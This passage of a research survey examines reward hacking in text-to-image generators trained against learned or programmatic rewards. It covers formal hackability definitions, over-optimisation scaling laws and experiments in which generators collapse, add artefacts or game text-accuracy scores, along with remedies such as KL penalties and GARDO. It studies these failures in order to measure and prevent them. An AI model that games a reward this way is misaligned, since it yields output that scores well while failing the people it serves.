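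The 4-billion-parameter model was 4 points less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter model on familiar pairs, but it improved Seedream much more. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs better predicts how much a reward model improves a generator. Five models are too few to confirm this, particularly since that accuracy rose with model size, and the two models performed almost equally well on FLUX.1-dev.

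*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and two similar methods, in which the language model itself serves as the reward model. For two of the methods, the model's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its answers. For the third, the relation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size.

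A rising overall score can also hide a worsening fault. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, the task completion rate rose during training while one type of failure became more common.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a surrogate could mislead training at all. Applied to image generators, two rewards R and r are hackable if some pair of generators, p and p′, satisfies

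E[ R ] under p < E[ R ] under p′, and E[ r ] under p > E[ r ] under p′

Moving from generator p to generator p′ raises the average surrogate reward but lowers the average target score. If no such pair exists among the generators being considered, the rewards are unhackable.

The earlier surrogate, which scored images with text accuracies of 0.50, 0.89 and 0.90 as 0, 1 and 2, is hackable by this definition even though it ranks them perfectly. If a generator switches from always making the middle image to making the best one 60% of the time and the worst one 40%, the surrogate's average rises from 1 to 1.2, but the target's average falls from 0.89 to 0.74.

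Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy change can almost always raise the expected surrogate reward while lowering the expected target reward. If a set of policies includes all small variations on some policy, two rewards are unhackable, meaning that this cannot happen, only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them is constant on the set. So if a generator can assign any probabilities to the images for a prompt, and neither reward is constant, an unhackable surrogate R must equal a · r + b, where r is the target reward and a is greater than zero.

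The proof relies on average reward being linear in the probabilities a generator assigns to images. If each generator is a point with these probabilities as its coordinates, the generators with the same average surrogate reward lie on a flat surface, and so do those with the same average target score. Unless the two sets of surfaces coincide, some change in the probabilities raises the average surrogate reward and lowers the average target score. This is still true among generators with a nearly optimal surrogate reward, because that set contains small variations in every direction.

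More proxy rewards can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts a single room is hackable, because it scores cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others.

The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking, because training may never move between the two policies. Under a narrower test used by He and colleagues, a surrogate fails if a generator that maximises it can have a lower target score than the original generator. The three-image surrogate passes, because the image that maximises it has an accuracy of 0.90. The surrogate with the one flawed image in 1,000 fails, because a generator maximises it by making only flawed images.

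### How the target score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the target metric and ranked pairs of answers. They trained smaller surrogates, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these rankings and then optimised the surrogates' scores. Because the target was a program, they could compute its score at every stage. The experiment measures only the surrogate gap, not whether people agree with the target.

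They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in target score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

gain = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n

gain = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the target score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the surrogate becomes unreliable as the model moves away from the original.

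If α = 2 and β = 1, the gain from reinforcement learning is d · (2 − log d). Its derivative is 1 − log d, so the gain peaks at about 2.7, when d = e. The gain falls to zero at d = e², or about 7.4, and beyond that the model is worse than before training. The KL divergence, d², is about 7.4 at the peak and 55 when the gain reaches zero.

A small change in β has a large effect on the best possible gain. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.8, moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain there by about a third, to 3.6.

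For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the same constants, the gain would peak at d = 1, or about 6 answers, and fall to zero at d = 2, or about 147. Gao and colleagues chose this gain formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

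Larger surrogates were safer to optimise against. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the surrogate grew, while α stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size did barely better than chance. Using 8,000 comparisons instead of 2,000 improved the results, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. The size of the language model being optimised hardly affected the KL divergence at which its score peaked.

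Gao and colleagues also worked out what the law implies for retraining. If developers retrain the surrogate at k evenly spaced points and α and β stay the same, the gain becomes

gain = d · ( α − β · log d + β · log k )

With α = 2, β = 1 and k = 4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 10.9, where the gain is also 10.9. This result is calculated rather than experimental and cannot hold for very large k, but it is consistent with the benefit of online adaptation in image generators.

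With GPT-4's judgements as the target, Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes DPO and similar methods. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so their data do not establish the curve's exact shape.

The same rise and fall can occur with rewards that are not learned. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a written list of criteria for medical answers as the reward. On a separate, harder test, the target score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 training steps, while the score measured by the training reward rose to 72%.

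An imperfect surrogate does not always produce this curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the target score changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. The score can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

### How much do more comparisons help?

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a model can safely move if its surrogate has learned from M comparisons. They assume a large pool of possible answers whose target scores are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability a. Both the choice of answers to compare and the original model's choice of answers are unrelated to the target scores. If the KL divergence is at most K, the average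 gain in target score cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2aM) ) )

The two terms in the minimum are separate limits. A small KL divergence allows only mild selection, roughly like choosing the best of e^K answers. The number of comparisons sets the other limit, because M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2aM suit the prompt, and the best of m normally distributed scores is only about σ · √(2 log m) above the average. The limit holds however developers train the surrogate, and Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a factor of about √2 of it. The result also holds if the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

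They therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(aM), which makes the safe distance d grow in proportion to the square root of log(aM). If a = 0.01, a hundredfold increase in data, from 10,000 comparisons to a million, doubles log(aM) from 4.6 to 9.2. The safe distance then grows by about 40%, and the limit on the gain rises by only about a third, from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

The theorem limits how much the target score can improve, but it doesn't imply that the score will fall. Beyond the recommended distance, the comparisons can't support further improvement, and the score may level off or drop depending on the surrogate's errors. The independence assumption is also strong, because it means a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. A neural surrogate does generalise to similar answers, and the model accounts for this only through *a*, which lets one answer suit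 several prompts.

Aouad and colleagues trained surrogates with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used them to choose among as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest target score rose in line with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, depending on the setting. For the smallest surrogate, log M fitted about equally well. The researchers tested how the best gain depends on M, but they did not test whether the recommended K is the safest or fine-tune the model that wrote the answers.

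### What carries over to image generators?

The mathematics of hackable rewards and of selection applies to any generator, and Gao and colleagues' experiment closely resembles LaSRO, where a surrogate learns from ImageReward's rankings. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger surrogates and more comparisons to delay over-optimisation in image generators too, but nobody appears to have fitted either of Gao and colleagues' curves to one.

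In RewardDance, larger reward models produced better images, but Wu and colleagues did not track an independent score against the distance from the original generator. Their evidence that larger reward models reduce reward hacking is that, late in training, rewards varied more between images with those models than with smaller ones. Low variation can mean that a generator makes the same picture every time, but it could also mean that all its pictures are good.

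Distance is harder to measure in image generators. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the KL divergence between two diffusion models has no simple formula. Developers can compute an upper limit by adding up the divergences of the sampling steps, but this may overstate how much the finished images have changed. Even with an exact measure, a safe distance for one training method might not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

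The largest open question is the effect of following the surrogate's gradient. Gao and colleagues used only the surrogate's scores in the experiments behind both of their curves, and so did Aouad and colleagues in theirs. LaSRO, ReFL and DRaFT follow the gradient, so they are also exposed to errors like the ripples in the sine example and may over-optimise sooner.

The effect of more data is also uncertain. If the gain grew as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, then going from ImageReward's 137,000 comparisons to the 5 million Arena votes would raise it by only about 14%. New comparisons of images from the current generator could raise it by more than this, because Aouad and colleagues' model does not allow developers to choose pairs based on what they have already learned.

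LaSRO's setup could answer some of these questions. Developers could train surrogates of several sizes on different numbers of ImageReward comparisons, then fine-tune a generator with each one until the generator's ImageReward score had clearly fallen. They could then repeat the runs with a method that uses the surrogate's scores but not its gradient, to measure how much of the fall comes from following the gradient.

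## What has been measured when generators are pushed hard against a reward?

Most published experiments of this kind train an image generator directly on a score, such as HPSv2 or text accuracy, without a surrogate. The developers raise the score as far as they can and observe how the images change. If the images get worse as the score rises, the score itself is flawed, so the experiment shows the metric gap. To measure the surrogate gap, an experiment would have to score the generator's latest images with both a surrogate and the metric it imitates. Only two of the experiments below come close to doing this.

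HPSv2 is trained to predict human choices, but it counts as a target metric here because none of the HPSv2 experiments below collected new choices of the kind it was trained on.

### Collapse onto one picture

When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score, the model collapsed onto nearly identical pictures, which is the best-known failure. A run lasted 2,000 updates of four images each. This is a metric gap, because the pictures did score high, but the score rates one image at a time and so doesn't reward variety.

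Clark and colleagues first tried to prevent the collapse with dropout, which switches off random parts of the aesthetic predictor during training. The images collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95%, so the cause is probably not one fragile flaw in the predictor. The team then added a bonus for differences between the images in a batch. A large bonus made the images more varied but lowered the aesthetic score, and the images looked overly stylised.

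Training on CLIP's similarity between image and prompt raised the similarity, but image quality declined after many steps. Rewarding images that are hard to compress produced harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms. A generator trained on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score sometimes drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple one. But it almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the generator before fine-tuning did so less than half the time.

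Kang and colleagues distinguish semantic collapse, in which images lose their recognisable content, from diversity collapse, in which they become too alike. They check for semantic collapse with scores that depend on the prompt, such as ImageReward and PickScore. To check for diversity collapse, they average the distance between pairs of generated images, using features from networks that compare images.

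### Artefacts that rewards overlook

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro, which builds an image as a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. The rewards were HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model called ORM that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and the sum of HPSv2 and the detector's score. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPSv2 plot stops at step 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

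Training on each reward mainly improved scores of the same kind. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's and ORM's scores. Training on the detector or ORM raised both of their scores but lowered HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. Scores from three other evaluators, including PickScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. Training on HPSv2 made the images vivid and over-saturated, while the other two rewards led to simpler scenes built around the requested objects.

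Structural artefacts appeared with all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They use example images and an automatic detector as evidence that such faults are widespread, but do not report what proportion of images had them.

They collected 202 pairs of images to test whether rewards penalize these faults. The images in each pair share a prompt, and people marked one as clean and the other as flawed. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

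| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
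| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 did little better than guessing. A reward that cannot detect an artefact neither encourages nor discourages it, so some of the damage may be a side effect of other changes rather than something the generator learned because it raised the reward. The aesthetic score and MANIQA are a greater risk, since they scored the flawed image higher about 60% of the time.

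Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, in the last row. They ask an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They left the model's weights unchanged and used about 200 labelled images to improve the question, with an automatic procedure that repeatedly reworded it based on the model's mistakes. The paper doesn't make clear whether those images overlap with the 202 pairs, so the 80% figure may be too high.

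They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table gives realism scores on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, for two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
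| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism every time. With HPSv2 it also lowered the aesthetic score, from 0.612 to 0.547 on the smaller model, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. But the smaller model's realism had risen under every reward even without ArtifactReward, which fits poorly with the paper's account of worsening images. Either the trained generator was still better than a weak original, or GPT-4o also misses many of the artefacts, and human ratings would have settled which.

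All of these runs used the rewards' own values, so the faults belong to the metric gap.

### Stripes, changing styles and lost variety

McAllister and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO and FDFO in runs of up to 1,000 epochs, using neither a surrogate nor a KL penalty.

With Flow-GRPO, the images improved slowly for about 500 epochs. Then grid-like patterns began to come and go. Vertical stripes appeared at epoch 600 and strong horizontal ones at epoch 830, in almost every prompt's images. The horizontal stripes were gone by epoch 835, so an evaluation at that point would have missed a serious fault. The style also varied, and at epochs 670 and 1,000 most images looked like simple cartoons.

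FDFO never produced the stripes, even though it used the same reward. McAllister and colleagues attribute the changes of style to the noise in Flow-GRPO's updates, which moves the generator in directions that the reward hardly constrains. The metric gap therefore determines which faults can go unpenalized, and the training method affects which of those appear. FDFO's images looked best at around 200 epochs, then became less varied and steadily more saturated with further training. PickScore, which was part of the reward, eventually fell as well.

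That reward was the weighted sum of PickScore and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the image matched the prompt. McAllister and colleagues also trained on each part alone, and tracked three control metrics that were not part of any reward.

| Training reward | Prompt alignment (OneIG-Bench) | Human preference (HPSv2) | Diversity (OneIG-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Poor | Good | Fell fastest |
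| Yes-or-no judgement | Much better | Not particularly good | Fell slowest |
| Weighted sum | Most reliable | Best, with FDFO | Fell at a rate in between |

Combining the two rewards improved alignment and preference because each covered something the other missed. Neither reward measures diversity, which fell with each reward alone and with the combination. At the same reward, the two training methods had lost about the same amount of diversity, so FDFO's diversity fell sooner only because its reward rose faster.

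### More accurate text, worse pictures

Text accuracy most clearly shows the gap between a metric and what people want from an image, because people can easily see what the metric leaves out. In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), the baseline methods began to over-optimise around the middle of training. Text took up more and more of the image, while the scenery, variety and match with the rest of the prompt disappeared.

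In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare images from four versions of FLUX.1-dev: the original, one trained with their method, GDRO, and two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training. The last three columns give the percentage of comparisons each version won.

| Version | Text accuracy score | Best text | Best match with prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.9 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
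| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Tie | – | 82.6 | 13.8 | 7.1 |

As Flow-GRPO raised the score from 0.87 to 0.95, its share of quality wins fell by more than half. Most comparisons of text ended in a tie, so people hardly noticed that the text had improved. GDRO had the same score as the earlier Flow-GRPO version but won on quality almost twice as often. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much quality a generator has lost.

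The metric can also score correct text too low. In one example, GDRO's text was correct but so slanted that its score from the text reader was only 0.50.

### Short runs in which every score rose

Training on a reward does not always harm other scores. Wang and colleagues, who developed FlowBP, trained three generators on HPSv2.1 with seven reward-gradient methods. They tested each resulting model on 400 new prompts with four held-out scores: PickScore, ImageReward, and UnifiedReward's ratings for prompt alignment and image quality. The table gives the smallest and largest gains among the seven methods.

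| Score | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 0.094 to 0.112 | 0.088 to 0.112 | 0.125 to 0.151 |
| PickScore | 0.79 to 1.00 | 1.02 to 1.20 | 1.17 to 1.53 |
| ImageReward | 0.417 to 0.503 | 0.382 to 0.506 | 0.484 to 0.524 |
| UnifiedReward, alignment | 0.063 to 0.119 | 0.184 to 0.268 | 0.010 to 0.053 |
| UnifiedReward, quality | 0.249 to 0.331 | 0.271 to 0.355 | 0.134 to 0.281 |

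Every held-out score rose in all 21 runs, but by very different amounts. On FLUX.2-Klein-base, DRaFT-LV raised HPSv2.1 by 0.136 but alignment by only 0.010. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised HPSv2.1 by less (0.088) and alignment by much more (0.210). FLUX.2-Klein-base started with a higher alignment score (3.64 against 3.32), so it may have had less room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because LeapAlign raised alignment by 0.053 on the same generator with almost the same rise in HPSv2.1.

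These runs also had no surrogate, so they show that the metric gap stayed manageable for a while. They lasted only 250 or 300 updates with 64 images each, or at most 19,200 images, compared with 160,000 in Clark and colleagues' long HPSv2 runs. Wang and colleagues' loss also stops rewarding an image once its HPSv2.1 score reaches 0.55, but the averages ended between 0.38 and 0.44, so this limit probably had little effect. The comparison includes no human ratings and no measure of diversity, which fell under every reward in McAllister and colleagues' longer runs.

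TDM-R1, which does use a surrogate, also raised all its held-out scores, but that result doesn't show how often the surrogate agreed with the target metric.

### Two experiments closer to the surrogate gap

Liu, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on DiNa-LRM, their learned reward model for latents, and used PickScore as an independent check. Both scores rose at first. Later, PickScore levelled off or fell, while DiNa-LRM's score fluctuated or stopped rising. The generator had begun to add unnecessary people to scenes and drift towards an anime style. But DiNa-LRM was not trained on PickScore's rankings, so some of the disagreement comes from differences between the two preference models.

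Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tracked how well a judge agreed with outside evaluators during training. Their main generator, Scale-RAE, can also interpret images, so it can also serve as the judge. The judge takes a finished latent and the prompt as input, and the reward is its score for the answer "Yes". In one version of the experiment, they froze the judge's weights while the generator trained. In all five runs, the judge's score rose while the average of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell. GenEval dropped by 7.6 points.

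The images stayed varied and free of obvious damage, but they matched their prompts less closely. For example, a cat turned from the window to face the viewer, and a white truck became a van. In a control experiment with a different self-reward, based on how confidently the generator could denoise its own images, diversity fell to 0.60, compared with 0.91 under the frozen judge, while GenEval changed by only 0.3 points. Semantic collapse and diversity collapse can therefore occur separately, so a test for one may miss the other.

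At first, the frozen judge's ranking of new images correlated at 0.76 with the outside evaluators' ranking. As the generator moved away from its original distribution, the correlation fell to 0.18. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the share of pairs ranked the same way fell from about 78% to about 56%, which is close to chance. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and the peak correlation after each update fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. LaSRO and TDM-R1 avoid this particular problem because they take new labels from the target metric.

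The judge was not trained to imitate the outside evaluators, so the decline reflects both gaps. It still shows how quickly a fixed judge's rankings can become unreliable as the generator's images change.

### How far can held-out evaluators be trusted?

PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of the same large CLIP network. If both give higher scores to saturated colours, training a generator on one will raise its score on the other without improving the pictures.

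Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap matters. Across their seven methods, the rank correlation between HPSv2.1 gain and PickScore gain is between 0.75 and 0.82 on all three generators. With UnifiedReward's alignment score in place of PickScore, the correlation is 0.82 on FLUX.1-dev, 0.39 on FLUX.2-Klein-base and 0.14 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Seven methods are too few for precise figures, but PickScore seems to provide less independent information than UnifiedReward's alignment score about a generator trained on HPSv2.1.

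The overlap is far from complete, though. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-LV on PickScore, the average HPSv2 score rose only about a fifth as much as when they trained on HPSv2 itself. When they kept HPSv2 as the reward but took the training prompts from another dataset, it rose almost four fifths as much. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the reward. Some of it may reflect legitimate differences in taste and some may come from exploiting the reward model's errors, but the scores alone can't separate the two.

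Evaluators trained on different data can also miss the same fault. On Hong and colleagues' pairs, neither HPSv2 nor DeQA reliably distinguished clean images from flawed ones, so a rise in both scores would not be evidence that artefacts had become rarer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report both UnifiedReward scores and human preferences. The earlier Flow-GRPO version had a slightly higher UnifiedReward alignment score than the original (3.288 against 3.257), but people chose the original for alignment much more often. The score reflected the damage only after longer training, when it fell to 3.116. When the training reward was GenEval instead of text accuracy, the UnifiedReward alignment score kept rising even for a version the paper describes as severely hacked, and only the coherence and style scores fell. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), two methods had comparable benchmark scores,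 yet people preferred the images from one of them.

Held-out scores are therefore more useful for detecting a problem when they fall than for confirming an improvement when they rise. A rise is more convincing if the evaluator works differently from the reward. GenEval, for example, uses an object detector, and on FLUX.1-dev all seven of Wang and colleagues' methods raised its overall score, from 63.3 to between 65.9 and 69.9. An evaluator also becomes less independent if developers use it to choose the best of many checkpoints, since the chosen checkpoint may score well partly because of the evaluator's errors.

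### Human ratings, FID and fresh target scores

Human ratings are the most direct test of the metric gap, but they are expensive, and many studies are small. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one author compared images for 30 prompts. Without ties, a method would have to win at least 21 of the 30 comparisons for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Raters who see only two images at a time also can't tell when a generator produces nearly the same picture every time, because that requires seeing several images for one prompt.

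FID, which Jia and colleagues used to choose checkpoints for LaSRO, compares the means and spreads of a classifier's image features with those of a reference set. With a single feature, the formula is

FID = (μ − μ_ref)² + (s − s_ref)²

where μ is the mean and s the standard deviation. Suppose the reference set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator whose standard deviation shrinks to 0.2 has an FID of 0.64. So does one that keeps its full variety but shifts its mean by 0.8, perhaps because the developers wanted brighter pictures. FID measures how far the images have moved, not whether people like the change.

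FID also doesn't use the prompts, so it doesn't measure whether an image shows what the user asked for. It can even miss a loss of variety, because if a generator makes one fixed picture per prompt but the pictures differ between prompts, the overall spread may hardly change. Measuring the average distance between images for the same prompt would reveal this loss.

Scoring new images with the target metric is the only one of these checks that measures the surrogate gap directly. It cannot reveal the metric gap. For example, if the metric is a text reader that scores huge letters too highly, it will make the same error on the new images.

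### Measuring agreement during training

A developer who trains with a surrogate can measure the surrogate gap at regular intervals:

1. Set aside 200 prompts that neither the surrogate nor the generator trains on.
2. At each check, generate two images per prompt with the current generator.
3. Score all 400 images with the surrogate and the target metric.
4. Leave out pairs that the target metric scores equally, but record how many there are.
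5. Calculate the percentage of the remaining pairs that both rank the same way.

With 200 usable pairs and 80% agreement, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 70% would probably be real. If the surrogate later learns from these images, the next check needs new ones. The check takes far fewer queries than the 15,360 in the SEIKO experiment. If the target is a person's choice, 200 comparisons would take about 15 minutes at the pace of McAllister and colleagues' labelling session.

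The surrogate and the target can agree less often on which of two images is better, even if the surrogate gets no worse. Suppose the surrogate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the images' target scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the surrogate ranks about 85% of pairs correctly. If training makes the images more alike and the standard deviation of their scores shrinks to 0.05, it ranks only about 65% correctly. The surrogate is then less useful for training, but the generator has not necessarily found a way to exploit it. Comparing only pairs with similar differences in target score helps to distinguish this effect from exploitation.

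Comparing pairs of images from the current generator can also miss an error that all its images share. In the earlier example, where a flaw raises the surrogate's score to 2 and lowers the target's to 0, strong optimisation made almost every image flawed, so nearly every new pair would be a tie. Developers should therefore also pair each new image with one the original generator made for the same prompt. In the example, the new image would almost always score higher than the old one on the surrogate and lower on the target metric.

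Methods that follow the surrogate's gradient also need a test on nearly identical images, such as the pairs that FDFO generates. A coarse metric will give both images the same score in many of these pairs, so this test needs more prompts.

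## What keeps the generator where the surrogate can be trusted?

Checking the surrogate against the target metric shows when the two diverge, but doesn't prevent it. Developers can change two terms in the formula for the ideal fine-tuned generator, p* = q · exp(R/β) / Z. They can raise β to keep the generator closer to the original, q, or alter R so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar images. They can also combine several rewards, in the hope that no image will get undeservedly high scores from all of them at once. Each of these methods can be used while also retraining the surrogate on fresh scores.

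Most of the experiments again use no surrogate, so they mainly show how well a remedy protects against the metric gap. Limiting how far the generator moves should also protect against a surrogate's errors, which are most likely on images unlike those the surrogate was trained on.

### Staying close to the original generator

The standard limit is the KL penalty, which developers usually approximate by adding up the squared difference between the two networks' outputs at each sampling step:

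penalty = λ · Σ ‖ f(xₜ, c; θ) − f_orig(xₜ, c) ‖²

Here f is the fine-tuned network, f_orig is the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* combined this penalty with DRaFT-1, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. With PickScore, SDXL made its best images at λ = 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at λ = 0.1. Developers therefore have to search for λ again for each generator. Each value requires a separate training run, which took 32 hours on an H100, so trying all eight values for one generator and one reward took 256 hours.

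The paper makes two further objections to the penalty. First, it applies to every sampling step, although the early steps determine which of many possible pictures appears and the late ones mostly add detail. A penalty meant to preserve variety should therefore be strong in the early steps and weak in the late ones. Second, the penalty pulls the generator back towards the original model's style, even when developers are fine-tuning to change that style.

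The experiment doesn't fully test the first objection. The penalty's gradient, like the reward's, passed only through the last sampling step, where a penalty is least useful according to the paper. A KL penalty concentrated on the early steps might have done better.

Early stopping needs no penalty, but developers have to decide which saved version of the generator to keep. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared each version's images with the original generator's, using the same reward they had trained on, and kept the earliest version with the most images that scored higher. A rule that relies on the training reward can't detect that the generator is exploiting it. When that reward is a surrogate, developers can instead stop when the target metric peaks, which guards against the surrogate gap but not the metric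 gap.

A third limit works after training. If a low-rank adapter has changed a layer's weights from W to W + BA, developers can use W + s · BA, with s between 0 and 1. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* shows that this amounts to a penalty of weight a on the distance from the original weights, with

s = 1 / (1 + a)

So halving the adapter corresponds to a = 1. The proof assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic between the original and fine-tuned weights, which may not hold after long training. Scaling requires no extra computation, and users can try several values of s in minutes. But scaling weakens the adapter equally in the early and late steps, so it also loses reward in the late steps, where variety is less at risk.

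The paper's own method, annealed importance guidance, separates the two. It runs both generators and mixes their outputs during sampling:

f_mix = γ(t) · f_orig + (1 − γ(t)) · f_tuned

The weight γ(t) falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so the original generator determines the layout and the fine-tuned one completes the image.

The study measured variety partly with a new score, the spectral distance, which compares the variances of image features along their main directions and, unlike FID, ignores any shift in the mean. For a single feature with variance 1, shrinking the standard deviation to 0.2 gives a distance of (1 − 0.04)², or about 0.92, while shifting only the mean gives 0. Across the settings tested, guidance balanced reward and variety better than the KL penalty or adapter scaling. In a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people also preferred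 images made with guidance to those from unpenalised DRaFT for variety and quality, without a loss of prompt alignment.

Mixing requires two network runs instead of one at every step where both generators contribute. It also discards what the fine-tuned generator learned about early steps. That loss matters little for a preference score, but if the reward is for object positions, the original generator would determine the layout and could repeat mistakes that fine-tuning had corrected. A two-step generator has almost no room for a gradual switch between the two, since the original would make the rough image and the fine-tuned version would only clean it up.

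### Penalising selected images or a selected fault

A KL penalty also holds back images that the reward judges correctly. GARDO, which He and colleagues developed in December 2025, penalises only the images whose scores look suspicious. For each image in a batch, it calculates

U(x) = w(x) − average of w₁(x) and w₂(x)

where w(x) is the share of the other images that x beats on the training reward. The other two shares come from the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward, which GARDO doesn't optimise. If an image beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores, U is 0.65. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the highest U.

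GARDO also replaces the reference generator with a copy of the current one whenever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. The penalty then pulls the generator toward that copy instead of toward its starting point. GARDO also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so good images that differ from the rest get more weight.

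The table compares runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 2,000 steps for GenEval and 600 for text accuracy. HPSv3 and diversity are the held-out evaluators. The aesthetic score and ImageReward rose too, but they are less independent because they are also used to choose which images to penalise.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
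| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

The ordinary KL penalty preserved the HPSv3 score best in both tasks, but the target score rose more slowly. The comparison is at equal numbers of training steps rather than equal reward, so it doesn't show how well the ordinary penalty would have preserved HPSv3 at a GenEval score of 0.95. Flow-GRPO, which includes such a penalty, did reach 0.95 after 5,600 steps, so much of the penalty's drawback is longer training.

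A strong penalty can also prevent a generator from learning something new. He and colleagues trained generators to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original generator succeeded 1% of the time, one trained with a strong KL penalty 9%, and one trained with GARDO 38%. But a weaker KL penalty gave 27%, almost the same as no penalty (28%), so on this test the harm came from the penalty's strength rather than from applying it to every image.

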